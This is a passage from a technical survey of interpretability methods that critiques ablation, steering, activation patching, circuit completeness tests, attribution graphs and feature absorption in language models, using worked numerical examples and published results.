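Heimersheim and Nanda's objection to replacing activations with zero, that zero has no special meaning, applies to attention heads and MLPs but not to SAE latents, which are zero on most tokens. If a latent has a value of 10 on 1 percent of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.1 and a random draw returns zero 99 percent of the time, so replacing it with zero, its mean or a random draw is nearly the same intervention. It is more informative to use the latent's value on a contrasting input, such as the same review with "dreadful" in place of "wonderful".

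Latents bring a complication of their own, because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend editing only the difference,

$$h' = h + W_{\text{out}}(z'-z),$$

where z′ holds the edited latent values. If the researcher instead feeds the decoder's output back into the model, the reconstruction error disappears along with the latent. In the toy SAE from the first section, this would turn (3, 4.5) into (3.24, 4.32) before anyone had edited a latent.

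### Deleting single-token latents

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, zeroed latents in this error-preserving way. They chose latents that stand for one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan", because there is little dispute about the correct label for these. For the removal experiments, they selected latents whose decoder direction is close to one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token on entry to the model) and clearly closer to it than to any other token's. The fullest comparison is on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, and uses two families of SAEs. Google's GemmaScope set has 16,384 latents per layer, and the research community's BatchTopK set has 32,768.

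They ran 4,096 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, through the model. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution and recorded the change in the logit of its target token. For comparison, they repeated this with random latents from the same SAE. Each had an average activation within a factor of two of the tested latent's.

| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
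| Single-token latents | 2,626 | 4,574 |
| Layers with a significant effect | 26 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Mean logit change, first quarter of layers | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Mean logit change, last quarter of layers | −0.262 | −0.182 |
| Median logit change, all layers | −0.0024 | −0.0050 |
| Median logit change, control latents | −0.00006 | −0.00006 |

A fall of 0.262 in the target token's logit cuts its odds by 23 percent relative to any token whose logit does not change. A fall of 0.0024 cuts them by about 0.25 percent, and for half of the GemmaScope latents, deletion lowered the logit by less than that or raised it. Effects this small can still be significant in all 26 layers because the test measures only whether deleting single-token latents tends to do more damage than the controls, which do almost none. The study is therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect and, in late layers,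 for a moderate average size, but much weaker evidence that any given latent is necessary.

The outcome measure is also narrow. The logits at a position score candidates for the next token, so when a latent fires on the word itself, the experiment measures how strongly the model predicts that the same word will come next. "Manhattan" rarely follows "Manhattan", so a latent might greatly affect what the model outputs about Manhattan but have almost no effect on this measure.

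In both families, deletions in later layers damaged the final logit more but disrupted intermediate layers less. Cho and colleagues measured the disruption to intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion into token scores, to an earlier layer. By this measure, deletions in the first quarter of layers disrupted the layers above them about 7 times as much as deletions in the last quarter for GemmaScope, and 16 times for BatchTopK. Later layers evidently absorb much of the effect of an early deletion before it reaches the output.

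The late effects do not seem to arise only because subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding could lower that token's logit, whatever the latent does. Single-token latents did more damage than controls with the most similar alignment at four of five GemmaScope layers. At layer 24, the mean change was −0.475 for single-token latents and −0.035 for the controls, while at layer 6 it was −0.005 for both. The check is imperfect because almost all well-aligned latents are single-token latents.

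For some words, the effect of deleting a latent depended heavily on the dictionary. At layer 22, deleting the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered that token's logit by 0.38 under GemmaScope and by 2.72 under BatchTopK. The researchers also matched latents from the two families by token and counted the later layers that each deletion significantly disturbed. The two counts differed by at most two layers for 93 percent of code and mathematics tokens but only 29 percent of function words. So a necessity result describes a latent in one dictionary, and a researcher who switches to another SAE has to run the test again.

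### Why removal can miss a feature the model uses

An SAE may divide one concept among several latents. If three latents each carry a third of the signal, deleting one removes only that third, and the output may not change if later layers depend only on whether the signal exceeds some threshold. Cho and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation when they compared top-k SAEs with different numbers of active latents at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Deleting a single-token latent lowered the target logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active latents, but by only 0.036 with 100. The language model was the same throughout, so the fourfold difference came from the SAEs. However, the trend was weak across individual latents, and it did not appear in SAEs that use a learned threshold instead of a fixed number of active latents.

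Copies at other token positions cause the same problem. Attention lets a model read information from any earlier token, so if several tokens carry information about the instruction "You are a dog", removing it from one of them changes little. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, represents its default assistant character and user-assigned personas. They give splitting and copies as their two reasons for steering latents rather than ablating them. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it.

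They conclude that ablation understates a latent's role. That may be right, but they label latents largely by what steering does, so the result has another possible explanation. The latent may play little part in the normal behaviour, while a strong push along its direction produces the behaviour by another route. Ablating whole groups of related latents at every position would help decide between the two. If the behaviour then disappeared, redundancy would be the better explanation.

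Self-repair is another cause of missed features. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), showed that ablating a component of a large language model can activate later, ordinarily dormant components that make up for the loss. They named this the "hydra effect". Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and removing it causes a later head to add an extra 1.5. The measured fall is 0.5, which is the effect of removing the head after the model compensates. If the researcher holds the later head at its original value, the fall is 2, which is the head's contribution in the unedited run.

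Showing that a feature is redundant takes more evidence than a weak effect from deleting it. Cho and colleagues call a latent locally redundant if its target token, read off the same layer with the logit lens, stays within twice its original rank after the deletion. About 70 percent of latents met this criterion in Gemma-2-2B, and 98 percent did in Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested with a third family of SAEs. But at least 99.96 percent of the control latents also met it, because deleting them had no effect on the token. The Llama latents, which met the criterion most often, also had by far the largest median effect on the final logit (−0.37). A token keeping its rank at one layer is therefore poor evidence that other features have compensated for the deletion.

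### What steering can and cannot get around

Steering adds a signal, so duplicates of a latent don't hide its effect. Danilov and colleagues added twice a latent's peak activation at every token position, and in separate runs subtracted the same amount. For each latent they produced 72 short texts from 12 prompts, in six groups of 12. A second language model judged whether the texts had changed consistently, and a latent passed if at least 10 texts in each of two groups showed its effect.

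Of 50 random directions per layer, scaled to the size of real latents, 36 also passed at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Their effects differed from those of the real latents, however. Between 69 and 85 percent of the random directions that passed had no effect that held across most of the six groups, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the real latents. No random direction made a persona behave like the default assistant. At this strength, the useful evidence is therefore which change appears in the text, because the presence of a visible change shows very little.

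Subtracting a direction in this way also differs from ablation. A latent's value is never negative, so ablation can only lower it to zero. Subtracting twice its peak activation goes well past zero, into states that no ordinary input produces. When the researchers steered negatively with some of the study's narrative latents, personas and story characters started to talk like the assistant. This shows that these directions can separate the two styles, but ablation would be needed to test whether the assistant would also reappear with a latent set to zero.

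### Patching through an unused pathway

Patching avoids extreme values because the copied value comes from a real run. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can still drive a pathway that the model does not use. Their argument concerns patches along a single direction. Given a direction v of length 1, the researcher moves the activation on prompt B until its projection on v equals that of prompt A, and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

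$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Suppose A is "The Louvre is in", B is "The Colosseum is in", and a component's activation has two entries. The first entry is 1 on the Louvre prompt and −1 on the Colosseum prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second entry is 0 on both prompts, though raising it would push the answer towards Paris. The model computes its answer through other components. In the paper's terms, the first entry is a disconnected direction and the second is a dormant one.

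Now we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two directions. The projections are 0.71 for the Louvre and −0.71 for the Colosseum, so the patch adds 1.41 × v = (1, 1) to the Colosseum activation, which becomes (0, 1). Its second entry has risen from 0 to 1, and the answer moves towards Paris.

| Copied from the Louvre run | Colosseum activation becomes | Push towards Paris |
|---|---|---|
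| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The patch takes the difference between the prompts from an entry that has no effect and writes it into another entry that never normally carries it. The clearest warning sign is that copying the whole component does nothing, since a patch should not usually do less than a small part of it. Copying the whole component does nothing because the two diagonal directions have opposite effects, which cancel when the researcher copies both.

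Using a value from a real run does not prevent this problem, because the projection copied from the Louvre run occurs naturally but the resulting combination (0, 1) never does. A removal test along the same direction does not reveal the problem either. Deleting v from the Louvre activation turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which pushes the answer away from Paris, so the direction also looks necessary. Lamsiyah and colleagues extend the example with a third entry that carries the real difference between the prompts. The patch then reproduces the other prompt's output exactly without changing the third entry. They suggest patching the disconnected and dormant parts separately, which would expose the problem because neither has any effect alone.

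The arrangement is easy to find inside an MLP, because the hidden activations reach later layers only through a matrix that compresses them. In GPT-2 small this matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no influence on the output, and the activations along some of them will differ between any two prompts. A method that searches for the direction with the strongest patching effect can combine one of these with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues applied one such method, distributed alignment search, to the task from the previous section in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary". It found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They report the same pattern for factual recall and link it to fact editing, where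 small changes to a layer's weights can alter a fact even if the layer does not appear to store it.

Their conclusion was limited, since they also found a direction for name order that held up under further experiments on how the model uses it, and they consider residual stream patches less prone to the problem.

### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the directions that Makelov et al. call illusory as part of how the network represents information. Natural activations vary along many directions, which can include directions that the next layer ignores.

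Their technical objection concerns the test for an illusion. As they describe it, the test splits the direction v into a part that does not affect the next layer and a part that does, then patches along the second part alone. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory. They apply this to a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x into hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, and both sides regard the direction (0, 0, 1) as sound, so it should pass. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, patching along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching along this part alone gives only 1.8, so the direction fails the test.

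This result depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the sound direction passes. The reply claims in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, which is wrong for this example. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which looks better than the sound direction's result. Either way, the test fails to pick out the direction that carries the signal in this network, so the wider point of Wu and colleagues still holds.

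They also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching along the direction in the MLP layers changed the answer as predicted in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in logit difference, which can be substantial without altering the top answer. The low success rate means that this direction was never a strong candidate for the whole mechanism, but it does not affect the geometrical argument.

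The two sides are closer on that argument than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues concede that the phenomenon will be common in MLP layers, and credit the examples with moving the field forward. Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could in principle contain pairs of directions that both represent a variable and cancel each other out, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair. They still disagree about which claim the patch supports. A successful patch is enough to show that the direction can control the answer, but Makelov and colleagues are right to ask for more evidence if the claim is that the model normally computes the answer through it.

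### Effects on the target and effects elsewhere

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, measured specificity in two models trained on single-cell gene activity. These models take a cell's genes as tokens, and a latent's label is a biological process, such as cell division, that is common among the genes on which the latent is most active. In the 18-layer model Geneformer, he zeroed 50 well-labelled latents at layer 11, one at a time, using 200 cells for each. The specificity ratio is the size of the logit change at genes that match the label, divided by the size of the change at all other genes.

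The median ratio was 2.36. Of the 50 latents, 30 had ratios above 2 and six had ratios above 10, with a maximum of 114.5. The average change was −0.116 at matching genes and −0.005 elsewhere, a ratio of 23. This ratio is much higher than the median because a few latents with large effects dominate the averages, while the median describes a typical latent. A ratio also doesn't show how large the effect is, since changes of 0.01 and 0.001 give the same ratio as changes of 1 and 0.1. It is best to report both changes alongside the ratio.

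The design itself partly explains a ratio above 1. The label comes from the genes on which the latent is most active, and zeroing a latent changes the activation only where the latent is active. Genes that match the label therefore receive more of the edit directly, while the edit affects other genes mostly through later layers. A fair baseline would zero other latents that are equally active at the same genes.

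In the second model, scGPT, the same test at layer 7 of 12 gave a median ratio of 0.98, and no latent exceeded 2. Taken at face value, this means the deletions did as much damage to unrelated genes as to matching ones. Kendiukhov attributes the gap to a flaw in the experiment. scGPT takes a measured activity level for each gene as input, but he had not kept these levels when he recorded the activations, so he gave every gene a value of 1.0 in the removal test. The model was therefore processing cells unlike any real one, and he expects the true specificity to be higher. This is plausible, and a rerun with the real levels would test it. Until then, we can conclude little about scGPT from this result.

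In Geneformer, ablating single latents had measurable effects on behaviour, although an earlier companion study had ablated whole attention heads and MLP layers and found none. Kendiukhov concludes that the computation is organised by features rather than components. Much of the difference may be due to where the edits were made. A latent in the residual stream sums what all earlier components have written along its direction, so zeroing it removes all of their contributions, whereas ablating one head removes only that head's share.

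A Geneformer latent can have a specific effect on a labelled group of genes, such as "cell division genes", without representing what controls them. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time, including 48 genes that regulate others. Most of these changes affected at least one latent, but the responding latents matched the genes a regulator is known to control for only 3 of the 48 regulators.

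### What each result allows a researcher to claim

If removing a feature weakens the behaviour more than removing matched controls does, the researcher can say that the output depended on that feature's contribution, for the inputs and replacement value tested. The claim should include the size of the effect. For example, the evidence supports saying that deleting a single-token GemmaScope latent in the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers lowers its token's logit by 0.26 on average, but not that the model needs this latent to represent the word. If the feature is a direction found by a search inside an MLP, the researcher should first check that removing the whole MLP also has an effect.

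If removing a feature does not change the behaviour, researchers can claim that the rest of the model produces the behaviour without it under those conditions. To call the feature unused, they also need to remove likely duplicates at the same time, cover other token positions, and hold later components at their original values so that those components cannot compensate.

A successful insertion supports the claim that the inserted direction can cause the behaviour at the tested strength and in the tested context. Danilov and colleagues identify two latents that shift the model between speaking as a character and speaking as an assistant who describes one, but they caution against treating these latents as necessary, sufficient or exhaustive. If an insertion fails to produce the behaviour, that is weak evidence against the feature, because the behaviour may also require another feature that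 is absent.

To show that a direction normally produces a behaviour, not just that it can, the researcher has to look at unedited runs. The part of the direction that later layers read should vary with the concept in those runs, and removing that variation should weaken the behaviour. In the Louvre example, the second entry is 0 on both prompts, so the direction fails the first test.

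## Experiments that test how much a feature set explains

To measure how much of a behaviour a whole set of features or components explains, researchers typically run the model with only that set active and report one percentage. This percentage can differ greatly for the same set, depending on what they count.

### Four kinds of coverage

Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews as positive or negative. A researcher keeps a set of latents and replaces everything else with its mean. The score is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one, and it averages 0 when the researcher replaces everything.

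| Reviews | Number | Full model | Set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtle | 40 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Misjudged by the full model | 10 | −1 | 1 |

The full model averages 3.3 and the set alone averages 3.18, so the set covers 96 percent of the effect size, which is the faithfulness score F from the theory section. Coverage over inputs is much lower. If we count a review as covered when the set supplies at least half of the model's score on it, the set covers only the 50 plainly worded reviews. It covers none of the model's errors, because it correctly classifies all ten reviews that the model gets wrong.

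The fourth kind, coverage of internal variance, is the share of the activations' variance that the latents reconstruct. It might be only 30 percent here, because the activations also carry information about film titles and grammar that doesn't affect the verdict.

The set's failure on the misjudged reviews raises its faithfulness, because its total overshoot of 20 there offsets part of its total shortfall of 32 on the subtle reviews. The average scores therefore differ by only 0.12, although the average gap on a single review, ignoring sign, is 0.52.

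### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported an early and influential test of a whole set. It studied indirect object identification, the task from the earlier sections in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to steer later heads, called name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Over 100,000 generated prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name.

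The circuit was tested by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's mean output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps what all the sentences share, such as that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name occurs twice. The MLPs were left running throughout, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' part in the task. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

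With only the circuit's heads active, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's. But a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness was no reason to include the backups. Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out all the name movers at once, which lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying.

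Their completeness test was the knockout version from the theory section, in which the circuit and the model have to stay similar whichever of the circuit's heads the researcher removes from both. With 26 heads there are about 67 million sets to remove, so they chose sets in three ways:

- Ten random sets produced only small differences between circuit and model.
- Removing one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers, also produced small differences.
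- A greedy search, which built up each set head by head to make the difference as large as possible, found differences of up to 3.09.

A difference of 3.09 is almost as large as the model's entire score on the task. The first two methods had already shown that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search both circuits did about equally badly. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. The difference is close to the worst case and not typical of a knockout, but it still means that passing a few random knockouts is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

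The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes this head affect the logit difference. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold (0.036 logits), especially since the researchers could choose the most favourable set for each head.

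All of these results come from 15 sentence templates. To test the account more widely, Wang and colleagues used it to design prompts on which the model should fail. If the model finds the answer by identifying the name that occurs only once, a second mention of "Mary" should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4 percent. This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection. It doesn't extend the circuit's coverage to the new prompts, because some heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the original prompts.

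### Errors that the circuit does not reproduce

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1 in 100 of the original prompts wrong, so an average over all of them barely reflects its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the prompts the model answers correctly from those it answers wrongly. For each group, they counted how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model. The results below are for the indirect-object task, with everything outside the circuit replaced by its mean. The last three rows are circuits from automated searches for important connections (edges).

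| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that always picked the correct one would score 100 percent in the fourth column and 0 in the fifth. The circuit of Wang and colleagues comes close to this, so it does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The automated searches aimed to match the model's full output distribution, so their failure did not come from rewarding correct answers. But the model's errors are so rare that ignoring them barely worsens a search's score.

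The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-2B erred on 38 percent of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1 percent of the edges matched 80.3 percent of the model's correct answers but only 54.4 percent of its errors. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues also gave errors half the total weight during an ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

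Errors might also be close calls, where any small disturbance flips the answer. To check this, they paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. For the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors hardly changed (94.9 against 14.8 percent). For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, with 2 percent of the edges, the gap reversed: agreement was 80.0 percent on all correct answers but 46.7 percent on the paired ones, lower than the 54.9 percent on errors. So a low score on errors sometimes means only that the circuit is unreliable on hard questions.

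Choosing a circuit by its average faithfulness can also pick the wrong one. In a task where a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, a hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 1.02 but matched 35.8 percent of the model's errors. A 500-edge circuit from EAP-IG had a faithfulness of 0.65 but matched 69.4 percent of them. On the prompts the model got right, the EAP-IG circuit matched 65.6 percent of the model's answers and the hand-built circuit matched 77.1 percent.

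### Recovering the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then asked which omitted heads were responsible for the indirect-object errors. They searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position and added 63 to the 26-head circuit. They tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
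| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original, output shifted towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Original plus 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Random additions of similar structure reached between 17.3 and 41.3 percent of the errors, with a median of 29.3, so neither the larger size nor a general bias towards the wrong name can explain the improvement. The loss of correct answers may be somewhat higher than the table indicates, since agreement fell by 0.85 points on a further 5,200 prompts, exceeding the preset limit of 0.5.

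With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original did, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of these to the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Copying the changed signal from these heads into the original circuit was enough to reproduce 120 of the 137 errors. Part of the change came from the object being given in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from a word such as "bone" with that from "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the steering heads at their earlier values, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences which name the model chooses, and the original account does not include this influence.

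This is convincing evidence that the original circuit left out something real, but the extended circuit is still a poor guide to when the model will fail. Based on the published percentages, it picks the wrong name on about 445 of the 26,000 prompts, and the model makes the same mistake on only 169 of them. It also disagrees with 106 more of the model's correct answers than the original circuit did, so the 63 additions bring a net gain of 31 matching answers. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

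### What the SAE leaves out

When the set consists of SAE latents, it also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that the latents don't capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes this error in its circuits, where each node is either a latent or an error term. The paper studies how Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, chooses verb forms, for example "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

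Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because a single error term is a whole vector that can hold any amount of unexplained information. They therefore measured faithfulness again without the error terms. Removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did limited harm, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped its performance, however many latents the circuit contained. This test can't show whether the residual error terms carry information that the task needs or whether the later layers cannot work properly on activations that lack them.

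Ablating only a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place. The latents are therefore necessary in this setting, but far from sufficient without the error terms.

Circuits small enough to read may explain much less than the headline results suggest. Marks and colleagues labelled by hand a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They had raised the threshold for including a node to keep the number of labels manageable.

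Their SAEs also show that variance and behaviour are only loosely related. The loss in this table is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. "Loss recovered" compares how much the loss rises when the model uses the SAE's reconstruction with how much it rises when the activation is set to zero.

| SAE trained on | Variance explained | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
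|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 83% | 0.01 | 95% |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 99% | 0.11 | 88% |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 96% | 0.58 | 95% |

The attention SAE misses 17 percent of the variance but barely affects predictions, while the MLP SAE misses 1 percent and harms predictions more. The residual stream SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss, but it still increases the loss by 0.58, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 0.56, a drop of more than 40 percent. The 95 percent figure is high only because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much, by about 12. It is better to report the increase in loss alongside the percentage.

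### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, scores a feature set partly by what it fails to explain. Its method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, an SAE-like network whose latents predict what the MLPs would have added to the residual stream. For a single prompt, the method then graphs how strongly the input tokens, active latents and error terms affect one another and the output. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes the same kind of graph for other models.

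Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error terms. Both use the effects entering each node, rescaled so that their sizes add up to 1. Every path traced back from the output ends at an input token or an error term, and the replacement score is the share that ends at tokens. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct input that does not come from error terms, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

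Suppose the output gets 60 percent of its input from latent B, 20 percent directly from the tokens and 20 percent from an error term. B gets half of its input from latent A and half from another error term, and A gets all of its input from the tokens. The replacement score is the sum over paths from the tokens to the output, which is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The completeness score is a weighted average of the error-free input shares, which are 0.8 for the output, 0.5 for B and 1 for A, with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3. This average is 1.4/1.9, or 0.74. Completeness is higher because it gives B credit for its link to A, although half of B's input is unexplained.

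Unlike N and F, these scores are computed without removing anything from the original model. "Completeness" also has a third meaning here. A graph contains only the latents active on the prompt, so even a graph with a perfect score would omit a backup that stays idle until another part fails. Researchers have to test the graph separately by changing latents in the original model and checking that the output changes as the graph predicts.

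A separate kind of coverage is the share of prompts that a method explains. The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. This figure is the researchers' judgement, not a measured score, but few papers give any figure for the prompts on which their method fails.

### Feature absorption

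A latent's coverage can also have gaps that do not show up in the reconstruction or the error term. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept does not activate on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific latent encodes the concept instead. Chanin and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it with latents for the first letter of a word.

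This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "begins with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about the word "short", so that the activation on "short" is (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly with two latents, each with a value of 1, or with a single "short" latent that points along (0.71, 0.71) and has a value of 1.41. Training favours the single latent because it means fewer active latents and a smaller total activation. The "begins with S" latent then stays at zero on "short", even though the activation still contains that information.

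To measure the absorption rate, a researcher needs inputs that certainly contain the concept. Suppose the "begins with S" latent does not activate on 150 of 1,000 words that begin with S, and a more specific latent supplies the missing direction on 120 of those 150. The "begins with S" latent then covers 85 percent of the inputs, the absorption rate is 12 percent, and the other 30 words are ordinary misses. The SAE could still explain 100 percent of the variance.

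Absorption also distorts tests of necessity. Ablating the "begins with S" latent on "short" has no effect because its value is already zero, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model doesn't use the first letter. Deleting the "short" latent has the opposite problem, since it removes information about the first letter along with the word. Cho and colleagues' deletion experiments on single-token latents could have the same problem, because a latent for "Manhattan" might also carry information about places in general.

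### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Researchers often support a claim about a circuit with both an isolation test, which keeps only the circuit, and a removal test, which takes the circuit out. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied both tests to image classifiers and included random circuits for comparison. The scores below are for one of its three models on 1,500 images, averaged over circuits of different sizes. F is the isolation score and N is the removal score, both limited to between 0 and 100 percent.

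| Circuit | Isolation (F) | Removal (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 78.1% |
| Latents found by the full method | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| Neurons found by a basic search | 23.0% | 95.2% |

Removing random latents destroys 78 percent of the performance in one model and 84 and 90 percent in the other two, so a removal score of 80 percent would not be evidence that a method had found anything. The basic search for neurons scored 95.2 percent on removal even though it did worse than chance on isolation. Isolation separates good circuits from random ones much more clearly here, probably because breaking a network is easier than keeping it working with few parts.

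The two tests can also measure different things. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, looked for circuits that determine how useful a question is for training a model. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and multiple-choice science questions, and scored usefulness in three ways, including EL2N and AUM. EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training, so it is high for questions that are hard for the model. AUM is the average margin by which the correct answer leads during training. For each score, they took the highest and lowest 15 percent of questions and ranked the model's 84,715 edges by their importance on each group.

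In the isolation test, the top-ranked edges processed the normal input while the rest of the model received a noisy version. These edges recovered more of the original output than random edges did. Output was measured as the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival, which reflects how well the model answers the question, not how useful the question is for training. Lee and colleagues calculated recovery as |T_circuit − T_corrupt| divided by |T_full − T_corrupt|, where T is the margin. Because of the absolute values, if the full model's margin is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, a circuit with a margin of −3 gets a perfect score even though it scores a wrong answer well above the correct one.

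The removal test did use the training scores. Lee and colleagues disabled the top 250 edges for EL2N and AUM, retrained the model and recalculated each question's score. The new AUM scores barely correlated with the old ones (−0.007 for the circuit from high-scoring questions), whereas the correlation was 0.940 when random edges were disabled instead. The corresponding correlations for EL2N were 0.024 and 0.898. They conclude that the circuits are causal bottlenecks for the scores.

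A simpler explanation is that disabling these edges left the model unable to answer the questions at all. A model that gives each of four options a 25 percent probability has an EL2N of √0.75, or 0.87, on every question. The questions with the lowest EL2N should have started near zero, and their scores changed by an average of 0.87, as expected if the model began guessing. The difference between high- and low-scoring questions also fell by more than 99 percent, as it would if the model were guessing on all of them. Disabling the circuits from high- and low-scoring questions did nearly identical damage, which is hard to explain if each circuit governs a different kind of question. Reporting the accuracy of the retrained models would show whether they could still do the task. If they could not, the removal test shows that the edges are necessary for answering multiple-choice questions, but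 the claim about training usefulness still needs a test that leaves this ability intact.

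## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

The true circuit in an ordinary language model is unknown, so researchers also test their methods on systems they have built themselves, where they can compare the reported parts with the parts they put in. They use this comparison to calculate the method's precision and recall. A method can score well on both and still miss a part that sustains the behaviour after all the reported parts are removed.

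### Planted features

The simplest ground truth needs no model at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. They then generated artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

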